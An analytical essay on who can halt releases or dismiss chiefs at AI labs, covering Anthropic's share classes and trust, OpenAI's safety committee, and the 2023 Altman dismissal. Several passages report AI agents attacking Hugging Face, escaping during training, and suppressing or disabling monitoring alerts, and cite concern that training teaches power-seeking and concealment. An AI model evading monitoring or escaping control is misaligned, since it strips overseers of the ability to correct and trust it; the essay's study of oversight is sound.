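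One of Anthropic's deals directly penalises slow growth. Anthropic may pay some of what it owes the chipmaker Broadcom with up to $42 billion in notes at 9% interest. The rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. On the full $42 billion, the increase would add about $1.7 billion in interest a year. Anthropic also told investors that new models drive its revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete, as The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported from the draft.

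Without these commitments, a lab might be able to afford to stop developing new models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of its computing went into training, research and internal use. A lab that stopped developing new models could support itself with its existing ones, at least until rivals' models were clearly better. But Anthropic has to pay for much of its future computing power whether or not it trains anything.

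The contracts are a serious obstacle to stopping indefinitely, but they are a poor excuse for refusing a delay of months, which Anthropic could afford. UA.News reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September. Observer reports that Anthropic expected to raise about $84.6 billion more by selling shares. Together these would cover more than three years of payments at next year's rate, even with no revenue.

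Investors cannot easily outvote Anthropic's founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share, but they can make it more expensive for the company to raise money. Some investors also sell computing power to Anthropic, so they gain when it uses more. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom all bought shares in the private sale that accompanied the listing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

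There is good evidence that labs face financial pressure, but much less that this pressure has changed a safety decision. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, largely because it bought $5 billion of short-term computing power (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Amodei asked the industry to slow down that same quarter. But some of the extra computing power probably went to customers, since Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. The best-documented case of financial pressure affecting a safety decision is still OpenAI's, where managers repeatedly refused chips to the Superalignment team.

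### Shares held by founders and staff

Amodei and his six cofounders own about 10% of Anthropic, according to The Korea Times. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the company's listing made thousands of employees millionaires. By NPR's figures, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee about $4.4 million on paper.

Many Anthropic insiders cannot sell their shares yet. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the locked-up shares become available in stages around the company's first earnings reports. Staff who want to sell at those times have a reason to hope that nothing alarming happens first. It is conjecture whether this makes anyone argue against a delay. Amodei thinks money has the opposite effect, and said at the Nasdaq that having stronger finances "only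 strengthens our resolve to do the right thing".

Anthropic's staff have voiced concerns despite their wealth. Axios quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, as writing in September that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. But an employee can write that without reducing anyone's wealth very much, while a vote to stop training would reduce it more.

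### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is the habit of judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one already wants. It doesn't require dishonesty, and a leader can easily fall into it when weighing the argument about less careful rivals, because nobody can measure the probabilities. In the version of the example where staying in the race raised the risk to 21%, suppose the leader puts his own lab's basic risk at 7% instead of 10%. He now calculates a risk of 19.5% if he stays and 20% if he leaves, so he stays. He has every reason to want his lab's risk to be low, and underestimating it by three points is enough to change his decision.

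It is hard to show that motivated reasoning has swayed any particular leader. Amodei's view of timing is at least convenient for Anthropic, since he dismisses the idea of a pause in 2023, when it trailed OpenAI and Google, but favours slowing down now that it is at the front. Still, his argument about the weakness of earlier models is good and may fully explain his view. He has also grown more worried as he has grown richer, which is the opposite of what motivated reasoning about the danger itself would produce. It could still affect his judgement of how safe his own lab is, where he would find a flattering mistake harder to notice.

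Umoh sees a similar difficulty for people who quit. The longer they worked on something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell whether they are dissenting on principle or trying to excuse themselves.

### Selection

People who think that nobody should build frontier AI rarely end up running a company that builds it. They don't found one, or they leave before they can be promoted to the top. This selection would produce leaders willing to press ahead even if money and status changed nobody's mind.

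Suppose 100 able people, all equally afraid of AI, each try to work out whether starting a careful lab would reduce the danger. Ninety decide it wouldn't and do something else, and the other ten start labs. The ten sincerely agree that a careful person should build AI, but their agreement is almost no evidence that they are right, because anyone who disagreed didn't start a lab. The same caution applies to real lab leaders when they agree that stopping would be a mistake, though not when they describe dangers in their own models, which they have seen and most other people haven't.

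Jacob Coxon's resignation fits this account. He left Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI, while Hubinger, who publicly said Coxon was correct about the danger, stayed. But one resignation among thousands of employees is only an illustration, and nobody can observe the people who never applied, so the effect of selection on the labs' leadership remains a plausible conjecture. If the effect is strong, a board that looks for a new chief executive inside the industry will mostly find people who have already decided to build frontier AI.

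### Whether a careful lab raises the others' standards

The labs' best reply is the "race to the top" that Amodei describes, in which a careful competitor changes how its rivals behave. In the example, if the careful lab's influence lowers its rival's risk by more than 2 points, staying is once again better than leaving, even though staying still adds 6 points by speeding up the race. So a fairly small effect on rivals could justify taking part, if it is real and lasts.

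There are two good examples of rivals copying a practice. Safety frameworks spread after Anthropic published its own, though governments soon asked for them too, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain the spread. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI quickly followed, announcing its own by mid-November, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded". But OpenAI's version may be weaker than Anthropic's original promise, and neither lab had to slow down to make its commitment.

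Relaxations can spread in the same way. OpenAI made its safety requirements depend on what rivals did, and ten months later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic did not say it was following OpenAI, and both may have been responding to the same pressure. Either way, having a careful lab in the field did not prevent the retreat, and Anthropic's example made it easier for other labs to defend relaxing their own commitments.

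The calls for a slower pace in September did not stop the releases either. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models by 19 November. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting progress, so the releases broke no promise, but they do not look much like a race to the top. A lab can also match a rival's voluntary practice while resisting a law that would require it. According to Axios, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

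Another difficulty with the reply is that a lab has to be successful before rivals will copy it. Rivals notice Anthropic's practices because it wins customers and researchers from them, largely by building better models. That success also pushes rivals to go faster. Anthropic cannot have much influence without causing some acceleration, and nobody has measured either well enough to work out the net effect. By November, Amodei himself no longer thought setting an example was enough. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports his conclusion that only a law could make every lab comply.

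## Who has the power to overrule or remove a lab's chief

Until Congress passes the kind of law Amodei wants, the main check on a chief executive who decides to press ahead is the structure of the company. Different people may hold the power to overrule the chief on a single model and the power to dismiss the chief. For example, a committee that can block a release may have no say over who runs the company, and directors who can fire the chief executive may not hear about a model before the public does.

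### Stopping a release at OpenAI

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to object when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object, subject to conditions that OpenAI accepted in a memorandum dated 27 October.

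The most important condition here is that the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*). The committee therefore does not have to show that Altman broke a rule. The memorandum also requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security, whereas Anthropic's directors have to balance their company's mission with shareholders' financial interests.

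But the chief executive or a designated alternative first decides whether to release a model, and an approved release goes ahead unless the committee steps in. To stop it, the members have to learn of a problem, understand the evidence and agree before the launch. With GPT-6 Astra, they had less than four weeks to do this after OpenAI's first public warning.

Much of the danger also falls outside a power over releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and the one that escaped in September was still in training. Blocking every release in 2026 would have prevented neither incident. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the committee oversees safety and security practices throughout the organisation, so its power over safety procedures may extend to testing and training. Still, changing a procedure is a less obvious way to stop a training run than ordering it to stop.

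The committee's independence depends on who sits on it. According to OpenAI's account of the 2025 reorganisation, every Foundation director at the time would also sit on the company's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who attends as a non-voting observer. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. It appears to have kept that promise in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, when the OpenAI Foundation put Paul Christiano on the committee without giving him a vote on the company's board.

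In 2024 the committee's other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If all three still serve, directors who also sit on the company's board hold a three-to-two majority.

Christiano is an unusually well-qualified overseer. He helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback, and later worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI systems. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and called these figures subjective. A steady 4% a year would come to less than 12% over three years, so he seems to expect the annual risk to rise.

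He gave two reasons for his alarm. Once AI can do all AI research, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the past nine or so years. Labs also train their agents to get as much reward as possible, which could teach them to seek power and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents suggest this is more than theoretical. He also listed "slowing development as necessary" among the things a lab can do by itself. Given these views, he would probably be willing to vote for a halt, but he has one vote on the committee and none on the company's board.

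### Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI Group's board can dismiss Altman. If the board refused to, the Foundation could replace it, because the Foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors. The Foundation owns only 26% of the company, but this power does not depend on its stake, so investors cannot outvote it to keep Altman in the job.

The Foundation's board and the company's board work more like one check than two, since nearly the same people sit on both. If the company's directors wanted to keep Altman, most of the Foundation's directors would already have made up their minds as members of the company's board. Altman was on both boards when the structure took effect. The Foundation has no shareholders, so its directors choose their own successors, and they have continued to appoint people to both boards. The OpenAI Foundation announced two such appointments: David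 Vélez, who founded the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY.

OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". That is a reasonable concern, because a Foundation board with no part in the business would depend on executives for information and might learn of a dangerous decision too late. But people responsible for a company's growth may be reluctant to interrupt it. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement was better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

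So a majority of the directors could remove Altman without asking anyone's permission, as their predecessors briefly did in 2023.

### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic calls its own arrangement "novel" in the prospectus, and divides control among five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | electing and removing four of the seven directors |
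| F | the seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | general shareholder matters, including the other three directors, with 50.1% of the votes |
| A | public investors, founders and staff | the same general matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them |
| E | employees other than the founders | "certain limited matters" |
| N | mainly business partners | nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

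The founders also own about 10% of the company, so together they would have roughly 55% of the general votes if they all voted the same way. Classes T, F and E carry no right to profits. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the founders' special votes do not shrink when the company issues more shares. Anthropic warns investors that the structure could make it harder for shareholders to vote out directors.

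Some coverage gives the trust more direct power than the prospectus does. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report in German, states that the trust can stop company decisions. The prospectus describes a power over directors instead. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* similarly concludes that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It could do so in stages:

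1. The four directors chosen by the trust vote to dismiss him. They are a majority of the seven, so they do not need the support of the founders' three.
2. If they refuse, the trustees remove some or all of them and elect people who are more willing.
3. The new directors hold the vote again.

The trust is meant to have five trustees. If they decide by simple majority, three people with no financial stake could start the removal of the head of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The founders have no equivalent power because they fill only three seats. Even if all the other founders turned against Amodei, they would need the support of at least one of the trust's directors to dismiss him.

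The same four directors could order Amodei to hold back a model if the decision reached them before the launch, but Kevin Frazier found no rule requiring that it reach them by then. The Standard reports that two of the four make up the board's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

A vacant board seat can also weaken the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, examined the company's charter as it stood in early October, before the company listed its shares. Jay Kreps, one of four directors chosen by the trust, had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected. Under that charter, the chief executive,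 Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the three trust directors had voted to stop a release and the other three had disagreed, he could have allowed it to go ahead.

He would presumably have had a conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal. But without a tie-break, a motion fails on a three-to-three vote, so he would have kept his job. For those five months, the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but had not done so. The trustees could have fixed this themselves by filling the seat.

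### Overriding the trust

How easily others could override the trust is harder to establish. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The prospectus's cover describes employees' Class E shares as having votes on some matters, which is consistent with his reading, but it does not list those matters.

The charter that loops studied gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting the trust's special shares into ordinary ones required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities in several share classes. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. This fits with Anthropic's statement when it announced the trust in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz's claim is therefore plausible, but the size of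 the majority matters. An override that needs nearly every founder and employee to agree protects the company against eccentric trustees, but if a bare majority is enough, the people the trust is supposed to restrain could override it.

There is a case for letting someone override independent trustees. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. After Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, several American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. A critic of the arrangement told Fortune (2026) that the independent directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". A lab's trustees, if they have no money at stake, might likewise make a foolish decision and lose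 nothing by it.

Anthropic's employees are a questionable safeguard against that, though. Most of their wealth may be in Anthropic shares, so they could lose a lot if the trust held back an important model. But many of them joined because they worried about AI, and they know more about the models than the trustees do. They might side with the trust as readily as with Amodei.

The founders' votes are more evenly divided than at most founder-controlled companies. Each remaining founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share, according to Financial Express. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore decide. Dario and Daniela Amodei would need the support of at least two of the other five. Anthropic defends the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to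 charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge reduces the conflict between their wealth and Anthropic's mission, but it doesn't remove their interest in winning.

Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, nobody will have a fixed majority of the general votes, and the board will move to staggered elections. The trust will still choose a majority of the board, so Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. How the trust behaves while the founders are still there may be a poor guide to how it would behave after they leave.

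Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its shares. The Standard reports that if the Class T shares passed to someone not committed to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. But the new holder could presumably choose directors who interpret those provisions loosely.

### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Founder control is common in technology companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions that Zuckerberg holds supervoting shares, which carry more than one vote each, in Meta. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold them in Alphabet. The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic, which has seven founders, with SpaceX, where the recent share sale concentrated power in Musk's hands.

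| Company | Who holds the votes | Who can dismiss the head of AI | Body with a safety mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Page and Brin together, just over half in 2025 | Sundar Pichai | Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, an internal group led by its cofounder Shane Legg |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 60% in 2025 | Zuckerberg | none known for AI models; Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts and accounts |
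| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | Musk | Musk | none known |

At these companies, it is much easier to replace the person who runs the AI lab than the person who has final authority over it. Pichai could dismiss Koray Kavukcuoglu this week. Alphabet's directors would have to decide to remove Pichai, and Page and Brin can replace those directors if they agree with each other. At Meta, Zuckerberg could keep his position even if shareholders who own most of the company voted to remove him.

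Stopping a release is no easier, because an internal council can advise against a model, but its members work for the executives who want to release it. None of the three companies has a known equivalent of OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, so it had no legal duty to weigh the public interest when it became part of SpaceX.

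Concentrated control can help safety. A founder who cannot lose a shareholder vote can hold back a profitable model without fearing for his job, as Zuckerberg did when he delayed Muse, while an ordinary chief executive might worry that impatient investors would force him out. But the same control also protects a founder who wants to take a reckless risk. Nobody inside the company can overrule him, so whether founder control reduces the danger depends almost entirely on the founder.

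### Authorities outside the companies

On 16 November 2026, California went further than its 2025 conditions when Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Legally, he claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a term for conduct that endangers the community, and broke a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

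Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The order would require OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). It could therefore cover testing that a power over releases does not.

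The fines might be trivial. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, and his office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the total would be $200,000, but it would be far larger if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading safety promise. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

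Published accounts of the suit mention no request for Altman's removal, and no court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He has a point about being singled out, because Anthropic's and Google's models also broke into other companies in 2026. Bonta could answer that the Hugging Face attack is a reasonable case to start with because hundreds of agents took part over more than two days.

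The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the defendants include the OpenAI Foundation as well as the business. A year earlier, the state had agreed to a structure that relied on the Foundation to oversee the company. The suit suggests that Bonta no longer considers that oversight sufficient, though lawyers often name a parent organisation just to make sure a court order binds it.

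He also had trouble getting information. His office opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company sent little more than public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office. If an attorney general with a subpoena can't get detailed answers about past incidents, he is unlikely to learn about a dangerous model in time to stop its release.

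California has a financial reason to be lenient with the labs. The Los Angeles Times reports that California AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which is some evidence that an outside authority will act even when that could cost it money. But he sued four months after the attack, and lawsuits can take years.

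Under Delaware law, investors in a listed public benefit corporation can also sue to make directors balance profit against the public purpose if they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The average Anthropic employee easily meets that test on paper. Winning would be hard, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. Members of the public who own no shares cannot bring such a case.

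The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, and fine a company that refuses. That would be expensive for any large lab, but it wouldn't stop the lab from training the model or using it internally in California. Amodei's proposed federal law would cover both training and internal use. No American regulator clearly has that power now.

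Pressure from courts and governments may still achieve what shareholders cannot. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted shareholder proposals on children's safety for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. That payment came long after the first complaints, which is bad enough when children are harmed. Compensation after the fact would not work for extinction, because no one would be alive to receive it.

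### Whether the overseers are able and willing to act

Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, who might therefore feel some loyalty to them or share their assumptions. Defenders can reply that somebody had to make the first appointments, and that founders who wanted an obedient board didn't need to create a trust. The trustees now elect their successors for one-year terms, according to Anthropic, so the founders' influence should weaken over time.

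But Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on the board committee that handles nominations and governance, so she can help choose directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls a majority of the board. The trust still has the final vote on its own four directors.

The trust has less technical expertise than OpenAI's committee. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health. In October it added Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Christiano was one of the original trustees but left in 2024 to work for the US government, and he now oversees Anthropic's main rival. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

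One reasonable defence of the trustees is that they choose directors and do not review models, so they mainly need to be good judges of people. An experienced scientist should also be able to tell when a company's evidence is weak. But their directors then need to be able to judge the safety evidence themselves. Reed Hastings cofounded Netflix, Liddell has worked in business and government, and Narasimhan runs a drug company, so he at least knows an industry that has to show a product is safe before selling it. None of the three is an AI safety specialist. When test results are ambiguous, they would probably have to rely on Anthropic's own staff to interpret them, whereas Kolter and Christiano could challenge OpenAI's researchers directly.

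Even a qualified overseer needs information that executives might prefer not to share. OpenAI's directors learned about the unapproved 2022 GPT-4 test from an employee, but a committee cannot count on employees to come forward. The company may also not know what its models are doing. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If embedded evaluators reported to the trustees or the committee as well as to management, the overseers would have a second source of information.

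Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify its trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. This presumably gave the trust time to object through its directors, but it is a narrower right than access to every important safety test. loops also complained that the trust agreement and a related voting agreement were secret. The voting agreement might commit the trust to choosing directors in a certain way. OpenAI's arrangements are easier to examine because the memorandum is public, though Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to disclose so little.

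Even an overseer who has the facts may hesitate to dismiss Altman or Amodei. Doing so could set off a staff revolt or a collapse in the share price, to prevent a disaster that might never have happened. Holding back one model for a few weeks is less risky, so the committee's power to halt a release is probably easier to use than any board's power to dismiss a chief. Anthropic's trustees can't halt a release themselves. If their directors won't act, the trustees' main remedy is to replace them, which is a more drastic step than delaying a model.

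Defenders of these bodies can argue that their powers work even when nobody uses them. If Altman expects the committee to refuse a model, he may fix or shelve it first, and outsiders would never know why. But Christiano himself wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, OpenAI's committee would earn more trust if it published what it had reviewed and decided, including the models it had allowed.

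## What happened when overseers tried to use their power

OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, and they did so on Friday 17 November 2023. By Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

### The dismissal and the four days after it

OpenAI was then a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's board governed both, and investors had no vote. Its six members were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and three independent directors who held no shares. The independents were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. A majority required four votes, so Sutskever and all three independents had to agree.

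Sutskever testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors left during 2023, which gave him his chance. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not tell Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

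The board's only public explanation, in OpenAI (2023), was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman. They expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed news of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist. O'Brien (2023) reported that Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, at first said the change would not affect the partnership.

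The board lost the support of its own appointees over the weekend. Murati pushed for Altman and Brockman to return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing. McCauley later testified that the directors had meanwhile heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and saying there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

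Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a merger with a competitor, Anthropic, that weekend. Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it, he said. He was "very unhappy" with the idea but remembered the other directors being much more receptive. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made contact first.

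On Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. They claimed that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever told the court in 2026 that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026).

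The directors were legally in charge throughout. Even after Sutskever changed his mind, the other three remaining directors could have outvoted him, but they chose to settle. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, though not yet their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman later clarified in court, at his lawyer's prompting, that the outgoing board had itself rehired him and appointed its successors, according to California Insider.

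### The law firm's review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, and the board gave Altman back his seat.

WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, and did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development", OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The firm found that the old board's announcement had described its reasons accurately, and that the board had the discretion to dismiss Altman, although his conduct did not require it to. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important outsiders and without letting Altman answer their concerns.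 They had expected the dismissal to calm the company's internal problems.

Some caution about the report is warranted because OpenAI did not publish it in full (OODAloop, 2024), and the directors who commissioned it had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. But the report confirmed that the old board acted in good faith and told the truth, which a whitewash would hardly have done. Sutskever also testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

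The former directors object mainly to the review's distinction between trust and safety. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, she testified that the directors learned from social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT (Daily Journal). McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. She also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit company, when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

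Their objection is a good one, because part-time directors cannot test a model themselves and so learn most of what they know about its dangers from the chief executive. If they can't believe him, they can't oversee safety, even if nothing dangerous has happened yet. But no director has named a model that the board considered too dangerous to release, and Toner told the court there was "no one single cause". WilmerHale can therefore be right that no particular danger led to the dismissal, even if the directors are also right that safety was a reason to care about his honesty.

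Salib argued in May 2024 that the resignations of safety researchers that spring made it harder to see Altman's dismissal as ordinary corporate politics. The resignations are better evidence of how OpenAI treated safety work after Altman returned than of why the directors had fired him six months earlier. Salib also says the board cited a lack of trust in Altman to share safety information, which goes beyond what its public statement said.

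### What the trial brought out

Much of this testimony comes from Musk's 2024 lawsuit, in which he accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit he had helped fund into a business that enriched its insiders. He asked the court to remove both men from their posts, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The board had already tried and failed to remove Altman, and Musk's lawsuit failed too.

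Four of Altman's former colleagues, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, testified that he had lied to or misled them. Murati had worked for his return, but she described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman disagreed with all four. He denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

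The testimony also showed how little the board had prepared. Sutskever had gotten most or all of his screenshots from Murati. She had heard from another executive why Altman left Y Combinator, and Sutskever repeated her account without asking that executive about it. The memo suggested several people for the board to talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had talked to them. Asked why he had not spoken to witnesses himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

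One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI announced in November 2023, had to go before the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft. Musk's lawyer contended at trial that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely claimed that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, assumed the allegation was true and said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one.

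Sutskever's conflicting interests complicate his testimony. He now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, but when he testified he still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. His account of the preparation is more believable because he was admitting his own mistakes.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they never decided who was telling the truth. The law gave him three years from when he knew of the conduct he was complaining about, and the jurors thought he had known for longer than that. The jury was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge thought an appeal might be difficult, because the date the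 time ran out was a question of fact.

Musk said he would appeal. In August he was still waiting for a separate judgment that would let him appeal before the rest of the case ended, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. A mediator was trying to settle the whole dispute, including Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims.

The outcome therefore doesn't clear Altman or show that a court would refuse to remove a lab's leader. But it shows that going to court is slow and uncertain. Two and a half years after the dismissal, the hearing on whether to remove Altman and Brockman was still under way when the verdict interrupted it. The case also put the court in an odd position, because the man asking it to replace a lab's leadership for the public's benefit was running a competing lab.

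### DeepMind's bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used the lab's technology. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the board met only once, at SpaceX in August 2015, with Musk as host. By the end of that year, Musk had helped launch OpenAI as a competitor.

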